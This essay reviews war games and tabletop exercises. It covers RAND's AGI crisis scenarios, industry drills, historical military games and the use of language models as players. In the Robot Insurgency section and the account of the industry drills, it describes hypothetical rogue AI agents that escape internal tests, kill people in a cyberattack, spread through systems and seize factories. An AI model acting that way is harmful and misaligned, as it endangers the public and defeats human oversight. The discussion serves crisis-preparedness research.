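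In 1995 RAND used the method to study cyberattacks for the Defense Department. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes six sessions held over five months with senior officials and people from the telecommunications and information industries. The scenario was a conflict with Iran over Saudi Arabia around the year 2000, in which computer networks in the United States were as exposed to attack as those near the fighting. The players worried that the government might not know who was attacking, or even whether a failure was an attack or an accident. They wanted someone in the president's office to take charge.

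Thirty years later, players in the AGI series raised much the same problems but took a different view of shutdowns. The 1995 players broadly agreed that switching off a whole infrastructure would not work as a defence, and some doubted that anyone could do it during a crisis. In 2025, all four groups that faced rogue AI agents wanted to shut down suspect machines and cut off vulnerable infrastructure. This may be because the machines in their scenario were attacking people.

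Molander and colleagues also noticed that players almost always seemed to find the problem more serious as the exercise went on. The researchers had come to see it as more serious themselves. The players may have learned something, but spending hours on a disaster could make anyone more worried about it.

### How a session runs

The AGI version requires no preparation from players, so RAND can repeat it with many kinds of people. The organisers invite 10 to 16 participants based on their careers and knowledge. Usually they play members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president on national security. Someone playing the Treasury secretary should represent the Treasury's interests but doesn't have to imitate any real secretary. The facilitator chairs the meeting as national security adviser.

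The crisis is usually set 12 to 18 months in the future. Unless the briefing says otherwise, politics, technology and the weaknesses of computer systems are much as they are today. An expert briefs the group on intelligence reports and public news, and answers questions. The group then discusses its aims, the options its imaginary staff have drawn up and the likely consequences, and makes its first recommendation to the president.

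In the second turn, the expert returns with more news, usually worse. The players make new recommendations, and the facilitator asks them to judge their first ones in hindsight. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to what someone could have done to prevent it or limit the damage, which is partly what the exercise is meant to get people thinking about.

RAND writes the second turn in advance, so a group that disconnects every suspect data centre in the first turn will still be told that the agents have spread. Players may regret a decision, but the exercise can't show them whether it would have worked.

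Note-takers record the discussion, and RAND analysts who watched it then sort the notes under three headings:

- key issues, the judgements on which the players' recommendations depended, such as who carried out an attack
- capabilities, the things players wished they had, such as a way to trace an AI agent to its owner
- playbooks they wished somebody had already written, such as one for shutting down vulnerable infrastructure

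Each entry suggests work that a government could do now. The analysts also include needs that the players only implied, so some entries depend partly on the analysts' interpretation. For example, if a player complained that nobody in Beijing was answering the phone, an analyst might record a need for a back channel to China.

### The Robot Insurgency scenario

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) give the fullest published account of these sessions in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. They ran the scenario with 50 players in four groups over two months, beginning in spring 2025. It is set in late 2025 or early 2026, slightly sooner than usual, and opens with the unexplained cyberattack that kills 26 people in Los Angeles.

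All four groups argued about who was responsible for the attack. They wanted to retaliate if it was China, but they needed China's help if it was rogue agents. If it was terrorists, they might need a broad coalition, preferably including China. Mobilising against China would alienate a partner the government needed if someone else was responsible, but asking China for help might show the attacker which networks were weakest.

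Players also looked for actions they would favour whoever was responsible, which they called no-regret responses:

- strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised
- planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles

These resemble the robust options that scenario planners look for. However, players didn't know what their emergency measures would do to the economy and society, and asked for more analysis. They also lacked a list of the most vulnerable infrastructure, so they used the homeland security department's general list of critical sectors instead. Whoever the attacker was, isolating a data centre could cut a hospital off from its records, so a cabinet might well regret it. Strengthening defences in advance seems much safer.

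In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and are taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals. All four groups wanted to counterattack but weren't sure how, with ideas ranging from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over an area. Every group also wanted international cooperation and thought that a back channel to China, set up beforehand, would help. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the communications networks the government would use to coordinate the response.

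The players agreed less about the details. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for recovery. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into machines, since an attacker might already control the software. But many machines might come from abroad, and two groups raised concerns about security and civil rights. In every session some players wanted a plan to keep developing AI for cyberdefence during the attack, though this would be difficult while the government was disconnecting data centres.

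### What the scripts settled in advance

An exercise provides only weak evidence for a conclusion that its script already supplies. The Robot Insurgency briefing left out the attacker's identity and asked players how they would deal with the uncertainty, so it isn't surprising that they wanted better ways to identify attackers. Their reasons are more informative, because they worked out for themselves that the best responses to China and to rogue agents would conflict, and anyone can check this by looking at what each response would involve.

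*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) reports on ten exercises in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. The exercises can't show whether AI could design such a virus, because the players had to accept that it had. Players gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning. This is a good recommendation even if the scenario is wrong, because both would also help against a natural pandemic.

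RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (2026) describes a scenario in which a Chinese information campaign exploits Americans' grievances about AI and lost jobs and ends in physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The games are evidence that people in a cabinet's position struggle to tell protest, foreign influence and sabotage apart in time to respond. They are weaker evidence for the players' reported conclusion that hostile messages succeed because people already distrust the government and AI companies, rather than because the messages are convincing. Players presumably learned from the briefing that the campaign was working, and they had no way to measure how real Americans would react.

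In 2026 RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, used the method in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight model with few safety constraints appears, so putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer solves the problem.

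These officials knew that criminals were behind the attacks, so they argued instead about whether they were in a national crisis, for which they had no agreed threshold. They were also reluctant to act against a company their government had promoted, since that would mean admitting a failure. One of their more practical ideas was to use public funding and procurement to get more information from developers.

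RAND has also published two larger syntheses. One covers five scenarios about AI outpacing governance. The other, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (2026), covers economic disruption. Each covers 26 games, but some may be counted twice, because both syntheses include a scenario called Business and Civil Society, run over overlapping dates.

| Exercise | Reported by | Games and players | What the script stipulated | What players concluded |
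|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | Smith and colleagues | 4 games, 50 players | An unexplained cyberattack turns out to be the work of rogue AI agents | Responses to different attackers conflict; government needs ways to shut down specific machines |
| Viral Uplift | Shenk and colleagues | 10 games, 119 players | An AI-generated virus causes a pandemic | Biological surveillance and early warning come first |
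| Societal Warfare | RAND | 7 games; former officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers | China exploits distrust of AI, then attacks AI infrastructure | Existing responses may be too slow; state and local officials may face the attack first |
| Loss of control and other crises | RAND | 26 games across five scenarios | AI advances outpace governance | Governments need plans for a loss of legitimacy, economic stability and technical control |
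| Economic disruption | RAND | 26 games, usually 10–16 players each | AI disrupts the economy | Job losses could outrun retraining and benefits; income tax revenue could shrink as spending needs rise |
| Europe | Shamir and colleagues | 3 games, 15–20 senior officials each | Criminals misuse a state-backed model, then an open-weight rival appears | Governments need crisis thresholds and their own means of evaluating AI |

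Players in several of these exercises wanted governments to be able to assess AI systems without relying on the developer. They said so in different countries and about quite different crises, which suggests that governments lack this ability. But the scripts made this conclusion more likely, because they tended to have officials deal with an AI system that its developer understood better than they did. A ministry can check its own ability by finding out whether it has staff who could test a new model next week.

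The lists of capabilities are also easy to write, because RAND asked players what they wished they had without making them pay for it from a fixed budget. A minister might have to choose between hiring AI evaluators and installing manual backups at water plants, and the exercises do little to help her decide.

### Exercises with companies

In a RAND exercise, players acting as the cabinet can only guess what an AI company would tell them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency instead included technology companies in two tabletop exercises it ran in 2024, and afterwards published a playbook. Microsoft hosted the first, in Virginia, about a security incident involving an AI system. Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, hosted the second, in San Francisco, about an incident in financial services.

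During the exercise, an official can ask company staff which logs exist, how long the company keeps them and who has to approve their release. The answers may be too optimistic, because companies that volunteer for an exercise are probably more cooperative than the rest. A company can also promise information more easily as the victim of an attack than as the developer whose agents caused it.

AI companies also rehearse on their own. In October 2026, Curi reported for Axios that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through scenarios for a political and public revolt after a catastrophe. They expected the catastrophe to be a cyberattack, most likely one that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. The attack could begin with agents escaping from a company's internal tests or with someone misusing an already available model.

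According to Curi, the planners assume that Democrats, strengthened by the midterm elections, would move quickly to shut down AI. They expect this to be difficult because Congress may not understand the technology well enough, the economy now depends heavily on AI investment, and nobody can recall the open-weight models that people have already downloaded. These obstacles are real, but companies that wanted to prevent a shutdown could also use them as arguments. Executives have little reason to look for weak points in those arguments, which is a good reason to have someone from outside the company play Congress.

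OpenAI told Curi that its teams discuss and work through a range of scenarios, so its exercises may cover much more than politics. Anthropic declined to comment. Without seeing the scenarios or any after-action reports, outsiders can't tell whether the companies have practised what RAND's players would need from them, such as handing over logs or shutting down agents on customers' systems.

Some security specialists think the industry is preparing for the wrong event. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* (2026) quotes Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, who called it "far-fetched" that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned. If Notch is right, drills for smaller attacks would be more useful. Much of the preparation would be the same, because a company needs to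 find its logs and reach the right officials after any attack.

### How far the results can be trusted

RAND invited its players, and many were not officials. Of the 50 in Robot Insurgency, 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere and 17 were current or former officials. Eleven of the officials made up the entire fourth group, while the third group had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. So when Smith and colleagues say that all four groups wanted something, that includes the group of officials. When they say that one or two groups raised a point, readers can't tell whether any officials supported it. Players also influence one another during discussion, so four groups that agree are closer to four independent opinions than to 50.

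Players' prior beliefs can determine what they recommend. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year. An American company then claims to have reached it first and asks for government support. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's. Those who worried more about safety would consider giving up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. An organiser could therefore get different recommendations from the same scenario by inviting different players.

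The researchers also made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario and its options between runs to sharpen the discussion. This is sensible for collecting ideas, but a difference between two groups could then be due to the players or to the new wording. In the economic synthesis, an internal AI tool combined the players' comments before staff reviewed the results for accuracy and completeness. Reviewers may not notice if such a tool makes players who disagreed appear to agree.

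None of these reports describes a comparison group. RAND could give the same briefing to a second set of officials and ask each to write down, alone, what they would need. If these lists matched those from the exercises, the two hours of discussion would have added little to the findings, although the players might still have learned from it.

RAND funded Robot Insurgency from its operating income and gifts from donors including Open Philanthropy, Longview and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, all of whom have funded work on catastrophic AI risk. RAND says its donors have no influence over findings or recommendations, but they could still affect which subjects researchers have the money to study. The 1993 study raises a similar question about funding, since the Air Force paid for it and it concluded that air power was "uniquely suited" to the missions ahead. But RAND paid for the Societal Warfare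 and economic studies from its own resources, which include unrestricted gifts, and both studies also recommend that government learn more about the most advanced AI.

Two RAND colleagues reviewed the Robot Insurgency report. Reviewers can catch a conclusion that the notes don't support, but they can't show what different players would have said.

These weaknesses matter less for RAND's aim of finding questions, capabilities and plans worth working on before a crisis. For that purpose, a good idea from a junior analyst is as useful as one from a former deputy secretary. Smith and colleagues call their results an initial view and say their list is not exhaustive. A government deciding how much to spend on an idea needs better evidence, and RAND's planned further runs could provide some. In those runs, RAND may let players identify the attacker quickly, or give them better-protected infrastructure,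 to see how much each helps. If groups that know who attacked them still can't agree on a response, money might be better spent on backup systems than on identifying attackers.

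## How well war games have anticipated real events

None of the AGI crises in RAND's games has happened, so nobody can compare the players' decisions with a real cabinet's. Armed forces have played war games for much longer, and some of the wars they gamed later took place. People often cite four cases when arguing about whether games can anticipate events, and the popular account of each is neater than the evidence supports.

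### The Pacific war at Newport

Between the world wars, students at the US Naval War College simulated a war with Japan in war games. The later games followed War Plan Orange, the navy's plan for defeating Japan. The faculty updated the rules as they learned more about each side's forces, and students experimented with new technology such as aircraft carriers.

In 1960 Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the Pacific fleet, told students at the US Naval War College that so many people had played out the war with Japan in war games there, and in so many ways, that nothing in it was a surprise. The blog post *War Games* (2013) reproduces a longer version of the remark, which makes an exception for the kamikaze attacks late in the war, in which Japanese pilots deliberately crashed into ships.

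His praise is weaker evidence of foresight than it sounds. If officers play a war in enough different ways, one of their games will probably resemble what happens, but nobody can tell beforehand which one. An admiral trying to predict Japan's actions from the games would have found many conflicting answers. The games can still be useful training, because an officer who has already faced a situation on a map may respond to it faster at sea.

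People also disagree about how much the games contributed to victory. *Midway to Milliseconds* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, credits the games with showing that carriers could operate independently of battleships, which helped the Navy at the Battle of Midway in 1942. The Hoover Institution calls it a myth that the college won the Pacific war simply by doing its job well. Navy leaders often dismissed the games, whose influence came slowly, through students who later planned campaigns and chose weapons. Nimitz had studied at the college himself, so he knew it well but also had some reason to be generous about it.

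The kamikaze attacks show the limits of Schelling's argument that games reveal what a lone planner would miss. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) quotes a 1961 passage in which Schelling wrote that no straightforward analysis will map every route and outcome hidden in a problem, whereas games do generate such complexities. But a game draws only on its players' imaginations. At Newport, American officers played the Japanese side, and apparently none of them ever ordered pilots to make suicide attacks, so more games with similar players might not have helped.

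### The overruled dice before Midway

In early May 1942, Japanese commanders met aboard the battleship Yamato to rehearse their attack on Midway, an American-held atoll. Curator Rob Doane tells the familiar story in the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021). The officer playing the Americans sent bombers from Midway against the Japanese carriers, and an umpire rolled dice and awarded them nine hits, enough to sink the Akagi and the Kaga. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was running the game, cut the hits to three, which saved the Akagi. The Kaga sank but reappeared in a game of the next campaign. A month later, American aircraft sank both ships in the real battle, and Japan lost four carriers.

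*H-006-1*, from the US Navy's Naval History and Heritage Command, gives a more dramatic version, in which the officer playing the Americans did exactly what Nimitz later did and the umpire ruled it impossible.

Doane doubts that the game predicted the battle so well. In the real battle, high-altitude bombers from Midway attacked the carriers but hit nothing, because such bombers could rarely hit a ship turning at speed. Dive bombers from American carriers did the damage. So Ugaki was probably right that nine hits were far too many. The story also depends on a single witness, the pilot Mitsuo Fuchida, who published it in 1951. Historians have since found several errors in his accounts, including a false claim that he attended the Japanese surrender.

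Even a sound correction can spoil a game if the umpire corrects results in only one direction. Fuchida complained that Ugaki frequently set aside rulings so that every operation went smoothly. If a plan has an even chance of working, and the umpire rolls once more after a failure but accepts every success, the plan will appear to work 75 per cent of the time. Ugaki could instead have lowered the odds for high-altitude bombers and played the attack again, letting the new result decide what happened to both carriers.

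A later round of games, ending on 25 May, may have given a more useful warning. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Countdown to Midway* (2009), it revealed a gap in the planned air searches that could hide American forces. When the battle came, Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the Japanese commander, did not know that American carriers were waiting northeast of Midway. The gap was further south, so closing it might not have revealed them, but it was a good reason to distrust the search plan.

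### The Vietnam games that did not stop the bombing

From 1962 to 1967, senior American officials and military officers played the Sigma games, which simulated a growing war in Vietnam. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* describes one played in April 1964, in which three teams of about 15 people tested proposed American strategies and umpires decided the outcomes by judgment rather than fixed rules.

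Across the series, the American side repeatedly tried and failed to bomb North Vietnam into giving up. Schneider and Ganz (2024) report in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* that the games pointed to a long and costly war that would cause political trouble at home. Even the first game, in 1962, ended with a warning that American troops, once sent, would be there for some time.

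Another game, in late summer 1964, was part of a study by several government departments. The Los Angeles Times' *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (1985) summarises an article about it by Robert Johnson, the State Department official who led the study. General Earle Wheeler led the team playing North Vietnam, which responded to American bombing by sending more troops south. A few months after the game, the United States began sustained bombing of North Vietnam, and Saigon fell in 1975.

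The warnings persuaded some people. George Ball, the under secretary of state, asked his superior why the government was considering air attacks when a recent game had shown that they didn't work. The director of the CIA, John McCone, also lost confidence in bombing. But Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, and General Curtis LeMay were among those who called the games useless and biased, partly because they thought the games underestimated air power. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results reached President Lyndon Johnson, but Robert Johnson thought the president had probably read them.

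The claim that officials ignored the games is only partly true. Robert Johnson said policymakers felt they had no alternative, because they expected any negotiated settlement to lead to a Communist takeover. His own committee couldn't suggest another strategy that would have prevented a takeover. A game can show that a plan will fail without producing a better one, and officials who believe they must act may then use the bad plan. An AI exercise that reveals flaws in a government's shutdown plan could have the same result unless somebody also works on a replacement.

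The critics' complaint about bias also had some basis. Under free adjudication, the umpires had to judge how much bombing North Vietnam could withstand, and Robert Johnson's committee had doubted the case for bombing from the start. The best argument for the games is that the same result recurred with different scenarios, rules and players, which makes it unlikely that one umpire's opinion produced it. But the same agency ran at least the April 1964 and July 1965 games, and its staff may have shared assumptions.

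### The fleet that came back

In July and August 2002 the US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million exercise with more than 13,500 participants. It combined computer simulation with live troops to test new concepts for winning a war quickly. The fictional war was set in 2007, against an unnamed Gulf country that most people took to be Iraq or Iran.

Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy. He expected an American attack and struck first, using missiles fired from land, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, as well as speedboats full of explosives (Zenko, 2015, *Millennium Challenge*). Within about ten minutes he had sunk 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier.

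General Buck Kernan, the head of the command, had the controllers refloat the ships because real troops were waiting to practise a landing that could take place only within a 36-hour window. This was reasonable, since thousands of people would have gained little from going home early. The American side also learned from the defeat and fought off later attacks.

The controllers' later interventions did more damage to the test. They told Van Riper's force not to shoot at transport aircraft and to leave its air defences in the open, where the Americans could destroy them. They also refused to let him use chemical weapons. Van Riper (2002) complains in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* that from 29 July the exercise director bypassed him and gave orders directly to his staff. A week later the Americans lacked the strength to attack four islands, so the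 controllers had the defenders of two of them surrender.

His report, which the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024, also describes how the controllers scored the opening attack. They worked backwards from the number of ships the Americans needed to continue, and ruled that the attack had destroyed only four, none of them a major warship. A retired naval officer separately scored the attack and counted major warships and four amphibious ships among the losses. He then learned that a fault in the simulation had stopped the Americans from shooting down air-launched missiles. Removing all the hits from those missiles saved only one ship.

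Senior officials denied that anyone had rigged the exercise and said it had validated all 11 major concepts. The U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* called it the "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". Zenko warns that most accounts rely on Van Riper, who had opposed the concepts beforehand and wanted to expose their flaws. But he also quotes the report's admission that controllers had restricted the enemy until "the end state was scripted", which supports Van Riper on the central point.

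Van Riper concluded that the command could present the exercise only as training. It seems to have worked fairly well for that purpose. Bell, the general who had lost the fleet, later set up at least 20 red teams, which challenge a plan by thinking like the enemy.

Millennium Challenge 2002 has a less clear record as a forecast. According to the National Security Archive (2024), the Washington Post employee who obtained Van Riper's report says its findings foreshadowed the challenges of the 2003 invasion of Iraq and later conflicts. But Iraq sank no American ships in 2003, and Baghdad fell in about three weeks. The exercise more closely resembled the years that followed, when opponents avoided American forces' strengths, much as Van Riper had when he sent sensitive orders by courier to prevent interception.

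### Which games people remember

People remember the Vietnam games because the United States fought in Vietnam. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* mentions that senior or cabinet-level games usually took place three or four times a year. At that rate there would have been 18 to 24 of them during the six years of the Sigma series, not counting games for more junior officers. To work out how often such games were right, a historian would have to go through all of them, record what each one implied and by when, and check whether it happened.

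This selection can also hide successes. If President Johnson had accepted the warnings and stayed out of Vietnam, there would have been no failed bombing campaign to prove the players right, and people might now cite the Sigma games as an example of officers exaggerating the difficulties of a war.

Organisers also control much of the record. In an exercise the year before Millennium Challenge, controllers told Van Riper that the Americans had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, though the American commander had never known where they were. The command then told Congress that the exercise had supported its concepts. Millennium Challenge might also have been recorded as a success if someone had not leaked Van Riper's complaints in 2002.

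Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that such problems persist. It says that the Pentagon's central database of games is full of half-documented exercises and that the department has no measures of whether its games are effective. The group wants Congress to fund a new centre for crisis simulation, so it has a reason to emphasise these failings. Even so, estimating how often war games are right requires better evidence than famous cases.

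### Role play against expert opinion

The best evidence comes from Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher who became interested in the subject after hearing about a New Zealand power company. In 1999 the company's executives played the managers of competing generators to see how a new electricity market would work. Their behaviour in the game was so unlike what they expected of the real market that they ignored the results. A manager later told Green that the exercise had foretold the future, "as we were to find out to our cost".

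Green collected real conflicts whose outcomes he knew. He or earlier researchers wrote a short description of each, usually with the names and other details disguised, and a list of possible decisions. One description, based on the 1975 dispute between Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates, concerned two unnamed countries close to war over a river. Green excluded the answers of people who recognized the real conflict.

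He then compared three ways of predicting the decision. Some students read the description and picked the most likely outcome. Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, did the same by email. Other students each took a role and negotiated, often for up to an hour, and each group's decision counted as its forecast.

In the first study, which covered six conflicts, role play was right 64 per cent of the time, game theorists 37 per cent, and students using their own judgement 28 per cent. Choosing at random would have given 27 per cent. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, added three conflicts and dropped one, with these results:

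| Conflict | Random choice | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government, over financial support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players and team owners, over pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Appliance maker and supermarkets, over a sales plan | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Two telephone companies, over a takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
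| Managers of a steel company, over new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| An employee and her manager, over her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria, over river water | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses and hospital management, over pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| **Average** | **28%** | **31%** | **31%** | **62%** |

Role play did better than the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of this would be (1/2)⁸, or one in 256. But when Green and a colleague asked 77 academics, managers and others how accurate they expected each method to be, the median guess was higher for game theorists (50 per cent) than for role play (40 per cent).

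The likely explanation is that a person working alone has to imagine how each side will react to the other, several moves ahead. Players only have to react to what has just happened to them, and the group sees what those reactions lead to.

### How far to trust the experiments

The conflict that Green dropped concerned a drug company's board, and the role play did not include the company's customers. Game theorists predicted it correctly 84 per cent of the time and role play 76 per cent. Leaving it out is defensible in a study of interaction between opponents, but it removed the game theorists' best result. Including it would raise the game theorists' average to 37 per cent and role play's to 63 per cent, so role play would still be well ahead.

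A more serious problem is that the game theorists may not have used much game theory. Green emailed 558 of them for the first study, and only 21 returned forecasts. They spent about 40 minutes on each conflict, and there is no evidence that any of them built a formal model. Those who had more experience or took longer did no better, but a team that spent a month on one conflict might have. Green accepts that his experiments tested game theorists and not game theory.

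Some commentators suggested that Green had chosen conflicts that didn't suit the experts, so he picked three new ones of types that game theorists had written about. The experts improved to 39 per cent on those three, but role play scored 63 per cent. The replication is useful but not independent. In 2005 Green knew of no comparable research other than his own and that of his colleague J. Scott Armstrong, who had gathered many of the original forecasts. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory*, had also argued that the design of the first study favoured the game theorists.

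The experiments don't test Schelling's argument, because everyone chose from a list that included roughly what had happened. Green or others had compiled most of the lists after the conflicts were over. A government facing rogue AI agents has no such list, and the real outcome may be something nobody would think to include in one, just as the Newport players didn't foresee kamikaze attacks. Only one of the eight conflicts was between governments, and none involved a technology that the parties didn't understand.

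Even so, the results show that a single session is unreliable. Individual role plays were wrong 38 per cent of the time, but the most common answer among the groups was right for seven of the eight conflicts. A ministry would therefore learn more from ten short games than from one elaborate one.

Expert players may also matter less than organisers think. Most of Green's players were students. In the steel company's case, he gave eight groups a self-described natural leader as chairman and filled the financial or planning posts with people good with numbers. Five of those groups were right, as were five of the other nine. These numbers are too small to settle the matter, and pay disputes are easier for a student to understand than nuclear strategy or AI.

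### Games as experiments

Green asked whether role play predicts what people will do. Researchers can also run the same game many times, changing one thing, to find out what causes players to act as they do.

Suppose researchers want to know whether a cyber weapon that can disable an enemy's nuclear command system makes leaders more likely to use nuclear weapons. They give 80 groups the same crisis and choose 40 at random to have the cyber weapon. If 20 of those groups use nuclear weapons, compared with 8 of the others, the cyber weapon probably caused the increase, because chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one in 100 experiments. With four groups on each side, the same rates would mean two groups against one or none, which would be very weak evidence of an effect.

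Random assignment deals with many of the weaknesses of the famous cases. Aggressive players are about equally likely to end up on either side, and fixed rules that apply to every group can replace an umpire who overrates cyber weapons. The researchers could also vary whether a group's own command system is vulnerable, to see whether fear of losing its weapons affects the group differently from being able to disable someone else's.

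It doesn't deal with all of them. A writer in War on the Rocks points out that games give players a strong bias towards action. If all 80 groups are too eager to act, the gap between the two sides may still be informative, but the results wouldn't show that real leaders with the cyber weapon would use nuclear weapons half the time. The experiment also can't show the effect of a weapon that the researchers didn't think to include.

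Few war games meet this standard. The same article reports that most of the self-described analytic games it reviewed had too few control runs or did not properly test whether their results could be due to chance. The main obstacle is the number of people and the time required. Eighty groups of five would need 400 players, preferably with some government experience, and someone to run every session. Some researchers therefore want to use AI players, which can complete hundreds of games in a few hours.

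## Language models as players and umpires

Language models are useful as players mainly because they are fast and cheap to run. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) automated a tabletop exercise about an AI incident. A small group of people needs 20 minutes or more to play it, while a model on an ordinary graphics card finished in under a minute. At that speed, an organiser can repeat the exercise often enough to see how much the outcome varies.

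Models can also play people who won't take part. No Chinese minister will join an American exercise, but a model can play one, though not necessarily accurately. Some organisers may prefer to have an AI play the AI, since a human can't play a superintelligence.

RAND was using computer players in the 1980s, but such programs could only choose among moves that a designer had listed. A language model can read a description of a crisis in ordinary words and propose any response, so designers can now automate open-ended games too.

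### How a model plays

Hogan and Brennen's free software, Snow Globe, works like this:

1. The organiser writes a brief for each role, such as a president who wants to avoid war at all costs.
2. The program sends each player's model its brief and the history of the game so far, and asks what it does next.
3. The players answer without seeing each other's plans for that round.
4. An umpire, usually another copy of the model, combines the plans into an account of what happens over the next month or year.
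5. The program adds this account to the history, and the next round begins.

A person can take over any of these roles, including the umpire's. Hogan and Brennen found that telling the umpire to "include unexpected consequences" was enough to produce events no leader had ordered, such as riots. The umpire also sometimes invents plans the players never made. Hogan and Brennen argue that invention, a fault in most uses of language models, makes these games possible.

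An AI umpire uses free adjudication, so the results depend on what the model learned about the world in training. If the same model plays every side and also umpires, one error in what it learned can affect the whole game. For example, if the model overestimates how easily a government can disconnect a data centre, the president will order it, the company will expect it and the umpire will allow it. A human umpire who knew about data centres could correct the error.

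### Comparisons with human players

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) gave experts and language models the same crisis scenario, a confrontation between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The 214 experts had backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or academia, and formed 48 teams that advised the president. Three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, each played 80 games. In each game, the model wrote a discussion among six imaginary advisers, then chose their actions.

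GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 of the 21 possible actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so a more capable model is not necessarily a better stand-in for people. A match means only that the difference in how often the model and the experts chose an action could have been due to chance. If half the human teams chose an action, a gap of up to roughly 18 percentage points could count as a match.

All three models were more likely than the experts to order ships to hold fire unless fired upon, and later to expand weapons production at home. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also made more use of a new AI weapon for automated targeting. When the briefing told players that the president's priorities were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese boats more often.

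The imaginary advisers hardly ever disagreed, even when the researchers told the model that they should. Their characters did not significantly affect their choices either, and teams of "strict pacifists" chose much the same actions as teams of "aggressive sociopaths". A war-game organiser could not have used these models to find out what a more hawkish cabinet would do.

Hogan and Brennen got a different result in a game where two fictional countries claimed the same province. They ran each pairing of leaders 20 times. Two doves went to war once, a dove and a hawk four times, and two hawks 14 times. The difference between one war and four could easily be chance, but the difference between one and 14 is far too large. They gave hawks and doves different goals, telling hawks to put the national cause first even if it meant war. Perhaps models follow a stated goal more reliably than a description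 of someone's character, though the two teams also used different models and kinds of game.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with groups of American students in four simulations, about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Mistral 3 and Qwen 3.5-Plus. They made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round, but only 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would have matched the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

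By the second round, the models predicted the students' choices about as well as random guessing would. Another group of students might have done no better, so researchers need to know how often two human groups agree before they can attribute the poor predictions to the models. The models' explanations are a clearer warning for anyone who wants a model to play the enemy, because they were mostly about stability and cooperation and contained little adversarial reasoning.

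### Why models escalate in some games

Long before language models, the US military tried replacing human players with computer models, which played more "rationally" but also used nuclear weapons more. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) raised the same concern about chatbots. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reported nuclear use in nearly every game Payne ran. Writers in *War on the Rocks* expected similar results but at first got almost the opposite.

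| | Rivera and colleagues | Payne | War on the Rocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 150 | 21 | A few in each of three set-ups |
| Sides | Eight nations | Two nuclear powers | Two nuclear powers |
| Length | 14 turns | Up to 40 turns | Several turns |
| Moves | Menu of 27 actions | Menu of 30 actions | Anything the players propose |
| Aims | Set for each nation, some in conflict | Gain territory in a crisis | Players' own, until the third set-up |

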